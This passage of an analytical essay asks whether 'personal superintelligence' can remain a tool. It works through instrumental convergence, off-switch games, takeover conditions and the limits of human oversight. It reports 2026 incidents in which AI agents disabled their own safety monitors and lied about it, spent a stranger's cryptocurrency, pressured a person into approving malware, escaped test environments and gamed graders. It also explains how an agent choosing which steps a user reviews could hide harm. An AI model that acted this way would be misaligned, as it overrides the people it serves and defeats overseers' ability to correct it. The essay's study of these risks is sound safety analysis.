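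Karnofsky had a partial answer to that loss too. The tool would report what further data it needed and why, and people would decide whether to collect it. As particular approvals proved unnecessary, people could let the tool skip them. This is sensible, and engineers do something similar with new equipment. But each approval takes time, so there is still economic pressure to remove approvals, and each removal makes the system a little more like an agent.

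Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always behave like a tool by doing nothing except talk. He grants that the agent needs enough data to learn when not to act. A bigger gap is that the proof covers only performance on the task, not the harm an agent might do along the way. Many parents would buy their teenager a car with a speed limiter, even though a car without one can do everything the limited car can and more.

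So both pressures make AI agents profitable, enormously so in some fields, but neither makes them unavoidable. Gwern himself concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters might stop people from adopting agents, though he expects the pressure to persist.

A system designed as a tool might still develop agency. Gwern says he thought this worry was mostly theoretical until he saw GPT-3, a language model trained only to predict text, play characters with goals. A model that can predict a schemer's next email has some of the ability needed to scheme, although that doesn't give it a goal to scheme for. Bostrom worried that a powerful enough search for solutions would find plans its users had never imagined and would not want. He even suggested in *Superintelligence* that giving a system an explicitly agent-like structure could make it more predictable and transparent. This is a good reason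 not to assume a system is safe because it is called a tool. It doesn't show that agents are safer in general, because users may be able to see an agent's goal clearly even when it is the wrong goal.

### Two proposals to stop short of agency

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and his colleagues proposed that developers build a "Scientist AI" with no goals of its own. One part would generate theories to explain what people have observed, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would keep track of uncertainty. Bengio and his colleagues want the system to learn only to explain, because ordinary chatbots learn by imitating human writing and then by earning the approval of human raters, and either kind of training could teach a model to pursue goals.

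With such a system, Marta's doctor could ask how likely her father's kidneys are to still work in two years if he takes a certain drug. If three theories of the disease fit the evidence and the drug works under only two of them, the answer should reflect that disagreement. The doctor would still choose and act. She would catch a mistake by comparing the predictions with what happened to earlier patients, which is easier than judging a persuasive recommendation.

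Bengio and his colleagues would also use the system as a guardrail for agents. It would estimate the chance that an agent's next step would cause serious harm, and the agent could proceed only if that chance was low enough. This is probably the more practical use, since companies are already selling agents, but it means that agents would still exist. The system would also need to make very accurate estimates about clever, unfamiliar plans, which are the hardest to judge.

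A Scientist AI also shares a weakness with Karnofsky's tool. Someone could write a short program that asks it which step would most probably lead to a cure, carries out that step, reports the result and asks again. The model inside the loop would still have no goals, but the whole arrangement would be an agent. A company could look for such loops and block them if it kept the model on its own computers, but not if it published the weights, as Zuckerberg wants to do with some models.

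Aguirre draws the line differently, using "Tool AI" for powerful systems that don't combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. He advises developers not to combine all three in one system. Some Tool AI would be agents in the sense used here, such as a self-driving car, which acts all the time but is narrow. A medical adviser could be both general and brilliant and still count as Tool AI if it left every decision to people.

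Superintelligence is by definition general and highly intelligent, so under Aguirre's rule it could not also be autonomous. He opposes building it now but leaves open that humanity might one day choose more sovereign systems, if people first learn to make them safely and decide deliberately.

### The objection from competition

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, made the standard objection to such restraint in posts quoted by Futurism soon after Zuckerberg published his 2025 letter. Adler thought it hardly mattered whether Meta aimed to automate work, because if everyone gets a superintelligence, business owners will get one too and will use it to automate other people's jobs if they can. He compared the letter to OpenAI's earlier talk of building AI only as a tool to complement people, which he said was "not possible". He argued that a company would need extremely restrictive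 rules on use and would "just get outcompeted by AI providers without those restrictions".

Adler's point about business owners is very hard to answer within Zuckerberg's plan, which lets people direct their AI as they like. His point about competition holds when only some companies restrict themselves, but he goes too far in calling a tools-only policy impossible. A drug company could also beat its rivals to market by skipping clinical trials, but companies still run them because the law requires every company to.

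Aguirre wants laws of that kind for AI. He proposes hard limits on the computing power that companies may use to train and run AI, and strict liability for harm caused by systems that combine all three of his properties. Developers of more limited systems would get legal protection from that liability. An agent that saves a day might then not be worth the cost of insuring it. Aguirre thinks governments could enforce the limits because only a few companies make the specialised chips.

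Limits on computing might stop people from building the most dangerous models, but they would do much less to stop people from giving autonomy to the models that remained legal. Training a superintelligence would probably take a great many chips, which inspectors could count. Turning a permitted adviser into an agent might take only a few lines of code and hardly any extra computing power. Liability would help discourage people from doing this, at least in businesses that have something to lose.

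In 2012, Karnofsky responded to the objection that competition would lead developers to build agents to gain power quickly. He answered that anyone that reckless would also ignore advice on making agents friendly, so the remedy was security that stopped people from launching them. Karnofsky later joined Anthropic. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview with Wiblin recorded in July 2025, he rejected the common picture of a race in which everyone wishes they could slow down but feels forced to continue. If he is right, competition is a weaker excuse than companies suggest, but an agreement to build only tools would also be harder to reach, because some developers would not want one.

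### Three thresholds

The economist Jakub Growiec names three thresholds at which AI stops being a tool: when it becomes an agent, when it replaces human work it used to complement, and when it improves itself.

Of Growiec's three thresholds, only agency stops a system from being a tool in the sense used here. A system can replace human work and still be a tool, as the pocket calculator did with a great deal of arithmetic, and an agent can complement its user's work, as a good secretary does. A system can also improve itself without being an agent. Karnofsky imagined a tool that goes through a fixed number of rounds of improvement, produces a better tool and stops. The other two thresholds matter because crossing them removes people's grounds for staying involved. While a doctor improves on the machine's choices, the hospital has a selfish reason to keep her. Once she makes them worse, it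 keeps her only if it values oversight for its own sake or the law requires it. And when AI systems design their successors, people lose some of their chances to decide what the next system will be like.

These changes may be gradual rather than sudden. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* takes self-improvement seriously but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, and its author hopes for a "co-superintelligence" of people and AI together. The evidence from late 2026 fits gradual change better. The public could buy agents, but the models that Epoch AI tried still fell short of an employee.

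### The assistant that works through the night

Zuckerberg's personal superintelligence is already an agent, since it works "24/7 on your behalf". If Marta had one, it might find at three in the morning that a trial of a promising kidney drug had one place left, and book the place for her father before anyone else could. She would want an assistant that acted without waiting for her, because a tool would only have listed the trial for her to read at breakfast, when the place would have been gone.

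She could ask the assistant to get her approval for everything. It might then send her two hundred requests a day, and after a week she would probably be approving them without reading them. Gwern sees signs of this in the American drone programme, which has struggled to find enough pilots to oversee its aircraft and whose remaining overseers risk approving decisions automatically. She could instead tell the assistant to ask her only about important decisions, but then it would decide what is important, and it might overlook her father's hearing.

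Superintelligence could probably be a tool if people were willing to give up speed and some ability, and to make those who were unwilling do the same. Zuckerberg isn't proposing this. When he calls personal superintelligence a tool, he can at most mean a subordinate agent, one that does what its user wants and stops when she tells it to. Aguirre's later essay, *Control Inversion*, denies that this is possible and argues that superintelligent agents would absorb power rather than grant it. Whether Marta's assistant would stay subordinate depends on its aims, and on whether she could notice and correct them if they differed from hers.

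## Whether a more capable agent would seek control over its users

Marta's assistant might care only about her father's health. The main argument that it would still seek control over her is that control would help it with almost anything it was trying to do. This argument does not assume that the assistant enjoys power or dislikes taking orders.

### Control as a means to other goals

If the assistant aims to give Marta's father as many healthy years as possible, more money would buy better drugs, and more computing power would let it test more treatments in simulation. If Marta switched it off, it could no longer look for places in clinical trials for him. If she gave it a new aim, such as cutting the family's spending, her father would probably get fewer healthy years, so its present aim gives it a reason to stop her. An assistant that cared only about restoring old paintings would have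 the same reasons to want money, computing power, continued operation and protection from new instructions.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Steve Omohundro (2008) predicted that advanced AI systems would tend to improve themselves, guard their goals against modification, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. He wrote that these drives would be present "unless explicitly counteracted", and ended by discussing how designers could improve on this default. Bostrom (2012) stated the version most people now use, which is that some means raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

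The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that agents won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful to them. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Agents might well seek some power, as most people seek a salary. But the argument for catastrophe depends on the far stronger claim that many agents would seek so much power that humanity would permanently lose its own, and Thorstad thinks nobody has established this.

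His comparison is fair, but it works because he has other values that outweigh the money. People who fear superintelligence doubt that a trained agent would have such values, or that the values would be strong enough to restrain it when the gains were very large.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that there is some truth in instrumental convergence, but that it may predict little, because one often can't say which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. A law degree and a fishing boat, for example, each open up possibilities that the other does not. He finds that the claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An agent that could have the degree, the boat and everything else would not have to choose between them. Superintelligence is the most likely candidate for such an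 agent, so the argument may be weak for today's systems and much stronger for the ones Zuckerberg wants to distribute.

### Why most goals favour staying on

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned part of the argument into a theorem. In a simplified version of its example, a household robot can let its owner switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or it can stay on and end up in the kitchen, the workshop or the garden. Nobody knows the robot's goal, so we draw a value for each outcome at random, in the same way for all four, and the robot goes wherever the value is highest. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest value, so staying on is best three times in four.

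Shuffling a fixed set of values gives the same answer. If the values are 10, 5, 3 and 1, there are 24 ways to assign them to the four outcomes. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of them, and the kitchen, workshop or garden gets it in the other eighteen. The theorem uses this kind of shuffling, so it holds for any starting values. It implies that when shutdown leads to a single final state and staying on leads to several, at least half of the shuffles make staying on at least as good. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) raised the figure to at least three-quarters for the original example. It adds that perhaps only one goal in a million would favour dying immediately in the video game Pac-Man, where a player who stays alive can still reach a huge number of final states.

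Turner and colleagues define power, roughly, as the best result an agent could get from its current state, averaged over many possible goals. If each outcome's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a robot that is off gets 0.5 on average, while one that can pick the best of three places gets 0.75.

The shutdown result applies to agents that always choose the best possible course of action and care about the long run. An agent that cares only about its next step has no use for later options, so it values a door that leads to two further rooms no more than a door that leads to one.

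The theorem is much weaker evidence about the systems that companies train, because it counts possible goals and developers don't choose goals at random. Thorstad gives the example of an old lady whom he could help across the street, rob, blackmail or murder. Most rearrangements of his values would make him a criminal, but he didn't turn out decent by luck, because his moral education made those other values very unlikely. Training could make such values very unlikely in an agent too. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good goal, but they warn that it may be hard to find one that gives no incentive to seek power in harmful ways.

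The count also depends on how we divide up the outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. Suppose the household robot can be shut away in its cupboard in ten ways, counting a different flock of imaginary sheep in each. With ten outcomes in the cupboard and three outside, the cupboard is best ten times in thirteen. A sensible robot would ignore the differences between the ten, but if counting outcomes misleads us about the cupboard, we should be wary of it elsewhere too. Turner and colleagues can reasonably reply that a kitchen, a workshop and a garden differ in ways that matter for many goals, unlike the flocks of sheep. Staying on usually does offer more that is worth having, but the exact fraction means little outside the toy example.

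An agent could also avoid being shut down without trying to control anyone. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted agents would gather resources at the expense of others, but they write that they don't yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower those around it. They also state that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. Turner and Tadepalli later extended the work to many imperfect decision-makers, provided that changing their settings could redirect them from one outcome to another. This partly answers the objection that no trained system is perfect, but it doesn't show which goals training produces.

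### When an agent has reason to leave its off switch alone

Even an agent that only wants to help its user has a reason to resist shutdown, since it can't help once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that such an agent also has a reason to accept shutdown, because the user may know something it doesn't.

In Marta's case, the assistant wants to enrol her father in the kidney trial. Enrolment is worth +10 to her if the trial suits him and −20 if it doesn't. The assistant wants whatever is best for Marta, but it isn't sure whether the trial suits him. It can enrol him without asking, propose the trial and wait for her decision, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it proposes the trial, Marta either lets it go ahead or switches it off, and she makes the wrong choice with probability *p*.

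If the assistant is 60% sure that the trial suits him, enrolling him without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, so it would rather switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it asks Marta and she errs with probability *p*, she approves a suitable trial with probability 1 − *p* and an unsuitable one with probability *p*. Asking is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *p*) − 0.4 × 20 × *p* = 6 − 14*p* on average, which is better than either alternative as long as *p* is below about 43%.

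| How sure the assistant is of +10 | Best it can do without asking | Value of asking | Asking is better while *p* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0, by switching itself off | 6 − 14*p* | about 43% |
| 90% | 7, by acting | 9 − 11*p* | about 18% |
| 99% | 9.7, by acting | 9.9 − 10.1*p* | about 2% |

The surer the assistant is, the less it gains by asking Marta. When it would otherwise act, the only benefit of asking is that she may stop a bad enrolment. If the assistant is 90% sure, the risk of a bad enrolment carries an expected loss of 2, so her veto can save at most that much. At 99%, the expected loss is only 0.2. Her mistakes also do more harm on average, because an enrolment she stops is more likely to have been a good one. At 99%, waiting for Marta is worthwhile only if she is right more than 98% of the time.

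Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person never errs, an agent that aims at her good never has a reason to disable the switch, and it has a positive reason to leave the switch alone if it is unsure whether the action would help or harm her. To show what happens when people do err, they describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Nobody would want that car to give the toddler an off switch. (In their model of human error, people go wrong mostly when little is at stake, which makes asking more attractive than it is with a fixed *p*.)

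A designer could make an agent less sure of itself, but an agent that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants does less good, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. The simple game also assumes that the agent can learn what the user wants only from her use of the switch. An agent with other ways to find out might disable the switch, investigate, and then decide for itself.

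Later versions of the game are not much more encouraging. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the human and the AI may each see only part of the situation. An AI that sees everything never needs to defer, and some simple measures that seem likely to encourage deference can reduce it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that when the human is fallible, an agent with no uncertainty will disable its off-switch.

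A superintelligent assistant would have more reason to overrule its user, because it would have better grounds for confidence than today's systems and would catch its user in more mistakes. If its confidence were justified, Marta would on average be better off when it overruled her, as the toddler is. She would still be dominated in the strict sense, since her decisions would stand only when the assistant agreed with them. Its confidence might also be misplaced. If the assistant is 99% sure that each trial suits the patient, but only 60% do, it will enrol people without asking and do 2 points of harm on average. Asking a user who errs one time in ten would have done 4.6 points of good on average.

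The argument so far assumes an agent that aims at its user's good. An agent with a different aim would not care that Marta switches it off only when it is harming her, so her decision would give it no reason to accept shutdown.

### What an attempted takeover would require

An assistant that overrules Marta about a drug trial is much less alarming than one that tries to take over the world. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out what would have to be true for AI to take power from humanity by 2070. As Thorstad presents it, his argument has six premises:

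1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build aligned agents than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some misaligned agents will seek power over people in ways that have a large impact.
5. The problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost its power.
6. This loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it permanently ruins humanity's future.

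Carlsmith assesses each of his six premises on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, so their probabilities multiply. If each premise had an 80% chance, the chance of catastrophe would be about 26%. The premise about incentives already looks well supported, since companies sell agents and compete to make them more capable. The premises about alignment and power-seeking are much more contentious, and the arguments for both usually rely on instrumental convergence.

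A misaligned agent would attempt a takeover only if several conditions held. It would have to be able to make long plans and carry them out. It would have to want something that control over people would help it get, and still want it after finishing its current task. It would need an opportunity, such as money and computers that people could not quickly cut off. It would also have to judge that attempting a takeover was better than continuing to work with people, even allowing for the chance of failure.

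For example, an agent might value a successful takeover at 100, continued cooperation at 60, and a failed attempt, after which people shut it down, at 0. It would then attempt a takeover only if it thought its chance of success was above 60%. If it valued cooperation at 95, it would need a chance above 95%.

### Reasons an agent might hold back

A misaligned agent might therefore do better by trading with people. They run the power stations and the chip factories, and an agent that wanted more computing power could earn money and buy it. It might instead avoid people and pursue its goals somewhere they had no interest in. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people could even reduce an agent's options, because it would have fewer others to interact with.

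While an agent needs people, trade gives it a good reason to be cautious. As it becomes more capable, people have less to offer it and less chance of stopping it. If cooperation were still worth 60 but the agent became 99% sure of winning, it would attempt a takeover. Its chances would depend partly on whether other AIs took its side. Even an agent that preferred trade would have more bargaining power than people, who might keep their property only as long as it suited the agent. But if the agent cared enough about people to value their freedom for its own sake, it might rate even a successful takeover below cooperation, and then it wouldn't attempt one, however likely it was to succeed.

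Its goals might also be too small to make power worthwhile. An assistant that only has to book one appointment is finished when the hospital confirms it, and taking over the hospital would only make that harder. This is a good reason to give agents short tasks with clear endings, but people will also want help with goals that have no natural end, such as keeping a father healthy or becoming a better friend. Even a small task can give an agent an incentive to go too far. An agent trying to make the appointment as certain as possible could stop anyone, including Marta, from cancelling it, so its designers would have to teach it how much certainty is enough.

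Developers can try to train an agent to defer. Thorstad thinks that sceptics about training rely too heavily on very simple systems, such as one that learned to collect keys when its designers wanted it to open chests. Language models are much better at understanding what people mean. Stuart Russell, one of Hadfield-Menell's co-authors, imagined a superintelligence that was told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gave tumours to everyone alive so that it could run more trials. When Thorstad proposed this plan to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, it refused and said that its goal would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm.

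GPT-4o clearly understood what was wrong with the plan. But an agent can know what people want without caring enough to stop, just as a burglar knows the householder would object. Answering a question about a plan is also easier than abandoning one halfway through a long task, when a forbidden step is the only way to get a result. In the months after Thorstad's June 2026 paper, companies disclosed a series of cases in which agents took such a step.

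### What agents did in 2026

Several hundred OpenAI agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR investigated the attack and concluded that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than in stealing the answers. Both motives concern the test, and METR's account doesn't suggest that the agents wanted to run the company they attacked.

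A Meta model also hacked another company that summer. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) counts five known cases in July and August in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta escaped test environments and reached real organisations.

Incident reports don't show how often agents behave like this, because they leave out the times nothing went wrong. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, which occurred in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%. The agents came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and their unsanctioned actions included trying to trick a person into running malicious code (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*). Rates from such tests may not apply to an assistant that books appointments, especially when the test asks the agent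 to hack something.

Anthropic later described one of the institute's tests, in which its model Mythos 5 had to break into a simulated network. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) recounts that when the model's early attempts failed, it invented false identities to pressure a real person into approving malware. Anthropic told the model that it was on the wrong path and was dealing with real people, but still found it "very difficult to shift". This counts more strongly against trained deference than the original attack does, because the model mostly carried on after being corrected. Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to behave this way.

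In October OpenAI disclosed four more cases, all from June, and rated two of them critical (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026) gives details. One agent needed to buy something to complete its task and paid with a cryptocurrency wallet that didn't belong to it. In its written reasoning it considered whether it had permission, then decided that the money was probably abandoned and that someone else might steal it anyway. Another agent took 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government website that had at first rejected its request. It questioned the ethics of this several times but didn't stop. Such notes may not capture everything that influences a model, but they give reason to doubt that an agent which recognises a moral problem will act on it.

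OpenAI also reported that two agents weakened the systems monitoring them during coding jobs. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors*, one switched off alerts meant for the company's security team on 3 October. The other removed its own monitor a few days later, then denied it to the programmer it was working for. ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) adds that both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards, but treated routine instructions as permission to weaken them. Neither agent was taking part in a hacking test, so these cases are closer to ordinary use. They also match Omohundro's prediction more closely than the other cases do, since an agent without a monitor is harder to correct.

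OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns. The Associated Press reports that the model was much better at completing tasks, but that the company had to weigh this improvement against the model's unauthorised behaviour. This suggests that agents do not become more obedient simply by becoming more capable.

### Overstepping for the sake of the task

The developers generally prefer a milder explanation than a desire for power. OpenAI suggests that the agents that weakened their monitors may have shown "benign" over-persistence, meaning they tried too hard to finish the job. It is still investigating whether they have a specific tendency to evade monitoring, and admits it doesn't have a satisfying explanation. Critics of the industry blame many of the incidents on poor security at the companies.

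In some cases, the model's motives do seem harmless. In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its task was to make up example tasks on randomly chosen webpages and perform them, and one of the pages had a form for tips. Sending the tip was irresponsible, but the model gained nothing from it.

The developers' reassurances deserve only limited weight because the developers are judging their own products. OpenAI noticed three of the four June cases only in August or September, and worse behaviour could have gone unnoticed for just as long. But the milder explanation also fits most of what outsiders know, including METR's account of the July attack. The agents were nearly always trying to complete a task or get a better score.

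Training could easily produce this behaviour without producing any wish for power. Bengio suggested in September that OpenAI's training had probably rewarded successful cheating. If an automatic grader fails to detect that an agent cheated, it gives full marks, and training makes the agent more likely to use the same methods again. In the hospital data case, another AI model checked the answers but did not consistently flag the unauthorised access. An agent trained this way could learn to treat rules, like software errors, as obstacles.

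Two details from OpenAI's October disclosures fit this explanation less well. One agent kept its access to an organisation's internal system even after someone had undone the changes it made there. Another, which was supposed to stay offline, kept developing a way to reach the internet after finishing its task. Both agents kept or pursued access that their tasks no longer required, as instrumental convergence would predict. But these are only two cases, and an agent that had learned to persist might carry on out of habit. An agent with a drive to rule would probably behave differently, for example by collecting money for no assigned purpose or making hidden copies of itself to avoid replacement, and the disclosed incidents include neither.

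The incidents are good evidence that an AI agent is more than an instrument, since a tool like a phone doesn't spend a stranger's money because its owner is in a hurry. They are weak evidence that agents want to dominate people. Such behavior is still a serious problem for Zuckerberg's plan, because his agents would work for billions of people with competing interests, and each agent might override strangers' wishes to get its own user what she asked for.

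Users have less protection than they might think. Most of the people harmed in 2026 were outsiders, but the agent that removed its monitor lied to its own user, a programmer, about what it had done. If Marta's assistant has learned to treat anything that keeps it from finishing a task as an obstacle, it will treat her as one when she hesitates over the kidney trial. Even without any ambition to rule her, it could enrol her father anyway and tell her that it is still waiting for her decision.

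## Whether people could direct a system more capable than themselves

Suppose developers fix the habits that caused trouble in 2026, so that Marta's assistant doesn't try to run her life or override her when she hesitates. She still has to tell it what she wants and check whether it has done that. Both get harder as the gap between its abilities and hers grows.

### Hiring someone who knows more than you do

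Economists call a human version of this difficulty the principal-agent problem. A principal, such as a car owner, gets an agent, such as a mechanic, to do something for her. He knows whether the brakes need replacing and she doesn't (hidden information). She can't see whether he fits new pads or just cleans the old ones (hidden action). A second garage could inspect the work, but it would charge her, so she usually doesn't ask (costly checking). Even a mechanic who isn't a crook may do a poor job if he cares a little less about her brakes than she does, or wants to go home on time. Bostrom called the problem of how to stop a superintelligence from doing harm the control problem, and *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) treats it as a principal-agent problem.

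A capability gap makes every part of oversight harder. The car owner could learn about brakes in a weekend, but Marta might never understand why a superintelligence chose one protein over another. The assistant would also take far more actions than a mechanic does, mostly in places she never looks, such as a hospital's booking system. She would have more steps to check, and each would take longer to understand. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way to assess agents before businesses use them, reports the burden of oversight alongside an agent's reliability and running costs.

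The usual remedy in economics is to pay for results. A mechanic who must refund the customer if the brakes fail has a good reason to fix them. But this works only if the customer can eventually see the result. Training rewards give AI a similar incentive, and the agents of 2026 had apparently learned to satisfy the automatic grader, like a mechanic who does only what is needed to pass inspection.

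### Why patients can direct surgeons

Greater capability alone doesn't put an expert in charge. A patient who knows no anatomy can refuse an operation, a client can tell his lawyer to settle, and a board can dismiss a chief executive who knows the company far better than the directors do.

These arrangements depend on the conditions around the expert. A patient can ask another surgeon, who is just as skilled and won't profit from the operation. Courts and medical boards can end a careless surgeon's career, and other patients will hear about him. Surgeons also work at roughly the patient's speed, so they can stop and explain, and the patient can usually think it over for a few days. Even so, experts sometimes escape control. Enron, the American energy company, hid billions of dollars of debt until it collapsed in 2001, even though an accounting professor chaired its audit committee.

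With a superintelligence, the law would probably weaken least, since courts could fine the supplier even though they couldn't imprison the assistant. Reputation would help less. A surgeon protects his name for a whole career, but a supplier can replace the model behind an assistant overnight, and the good record belongs to the old model. The only rival experts would be other AIs. The system would also work faster than people unless they deliberately slowed it down.

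A surgeon's advantage over Marta is also narrow. He knows more about kidneys, but he is no better at haggling, and she can often tell when he is dodging a question. A superintelligence would be better than her at persuasion too, so she would lose the ordinary ways of judging an expert whose work she can't follow.

### Checking 50 steps out of 5,000

Suppose the assistant takes 5,000 steps a day, five of them harmful, and Marta checks 50 at random. Each harmful step has a 1% chance of being in her sample, so she has about a 5% chance (1 − 0.99⁵) of seeing at least one of the five that day.

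Checking 50 steps a day, at a minute each, takes her 50 minutes. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful step each day, she would need to check about 2,250 steps, which would take more than 37 hours. If she keeps checking 50 a day for a month, she has a 78% chance of seeing at least one, but by then the assistant has taken 150 harmful steps. Random checks are therefore a decent way to discover a recurring problem, but they are unlikely to prevent any particular harm. These figures also assume that she recognises every harmful step she checks. If she recognises only one in ten, her chance after a month falls to 14%.

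If the assistant chooses the 50 steps she sees, instead of their being picked at random, it could keep her chance of seeing a harmful one at zero forever, because it has 4,995 harmless ones to pick from. This wouldn't take any deceit. An honest assistant that showed her the steps it had doubts about would leave out those it wrongly believed to be fine, and these might be exactly the harmful ones. If its doubts were accurate, she would see all five harmful steps every day, far more than random checking would find. But when all 50 steps are harmless, she can't tell whether there were no harmful steps that day or the assistant failed to select them.

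She could let the assistant pick 25 steps for her to review and draw another 25 at random. The random half would give her about a 2.5% chance a day of catching something the assistant missed or hid. But she would need a complete record that the assistant couldn't edit, and two of OpenAI's agents weakened their own monitoring during ordinary coding work. Some harms also can't be seen in any single step. For example, one step might copy her father's insurance number, and another, an hour later, might fill in a stranger's form.

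Marta would probably get worse at checking over time. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation in which the more a system does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply this idea to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). They cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Their remedies include deliberate pauses, rotating supervisors, and practice without AI. These might suit a hospital, but few people would practice at home to stay able to supervise their own assistants.

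### Aguirre's argument that control would fail

Aguirre thinks better supervision could not solve this. In *Control Inversion*, he separates control from alignment and lists five things that meaningful human control requires:

- comprehensibility, so that people can understand what the system is doing
- goal modification, so that they can change what it aims at
- behavioural boundaries, so that they can set limits it will keep to
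- decision override, so that they can reverse a particular choice
- emergency shutdown, so that they can stop it altogether

He argues that people could not have this kind of control over a superintelligence, for three reasons: conflict, speed and complexity, and the circumstances in which companies build AI.

According to the argument from conflict, control pits people against something faster, more strategic and more capable than they are, and they would lose no matter what restrictions they started with. The best objection is that an agent might not be an opponent. Max Harms, in an interview with Wiblin, proposes training AI to defer to people as its *only* goal, with no moral values of its own. Other approaches treat deference as a limit on some further goal, such as making the world good, and that goal gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*,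 define a version of deference mathematically and prove that an agent which meets the definition shuts down when it should, preserves the person's autonomy and avoids harming them.

The proof shows that deference is a coherent aim, but not that anyone can train a superintelligence to have it. Harms thinks current training pushes models away from deference, because it rewards them for persisting and acquiring resources. An agent that only defers will also defer to a cruel user as readily as to a kind one. Still, if people could build such an agent, Aguirre's argument from conflict would not apply to it.

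His argument from speed and complexity is meant to hold even if alignment is perfect. He imagines a chief executive who lives at one-fiftieth of the speed of her own company. While she sleeps for eight hours, the company gets through 400 hours, or ten ordinary working weeks. As Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, explains the analogy, her staff mean well, but they can't keep waiting for her, so they find ways around her and end up running the company themselves. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, and he found this "quite persuasive".)

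But software can be paused for a week without the harm this would do to a company, which has customers to serve and wages to pay. Bostrom's list of control methods includes "stunting", or running the AI on inferior hardware, and people could likewise make it pause before important decisions. The chief executive also doesn't need to follow everything. She could decide which countries the company operates in and how much it may borrow, and leave the rest alone. Many of the decisions people care about also happen at a human pace, such as those in a year-long kidney trial.

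This objection seems right but incomplete. Some of Aguirre's five conditions can hold when others fail, and a railway passenger can pull the emergency cord without understanding locomotives, but she has to know when to pull it. If Marta can't tell a good treatment plan from a bad one, she can still override the assistant or switch it off, but only more or less at random. So comprehensibility matters more than the other conditions, and it is probably the first to fail. People might still be able to stop a superintelligence after losing most of the knowledge they need to decide when to do it.

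Aguirre's remaining argument is that competition between developers, economic pressure to delegate, and AI systems that spread on their own would undermine good controls even if they existed. This is the best supported of the three, but it describes how people behave now, and people can change that. He notes that governments have put enormous effort into controlling their most powerful weapons. He also allows that a controlled superintelligence might be possible in theory if developers used formally verified systems (ones with a mathematical proof that they meet their specification) and expanded the systems' abilities gradually, though he thinks this would take a near-complete reversal of current priorities. He therefore makes a strong case that control would fail by default, but a weaker one than his phrase "fundamentally uncontrollable" suggests.

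### AI that out-argues experts

Marta would learn about her options mainly from the assistant's explanations, so it matters how easily AI can change people's minds. The best evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Oxford, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

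In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared their change in agreement with that of a control group who chatted about a non-political topic instead.

| Who did the persuading | Average shift, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
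|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them came back for eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, but it still led by 4.1 points afterwards. In a separate experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased donations by 21.3 pence on average, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity.

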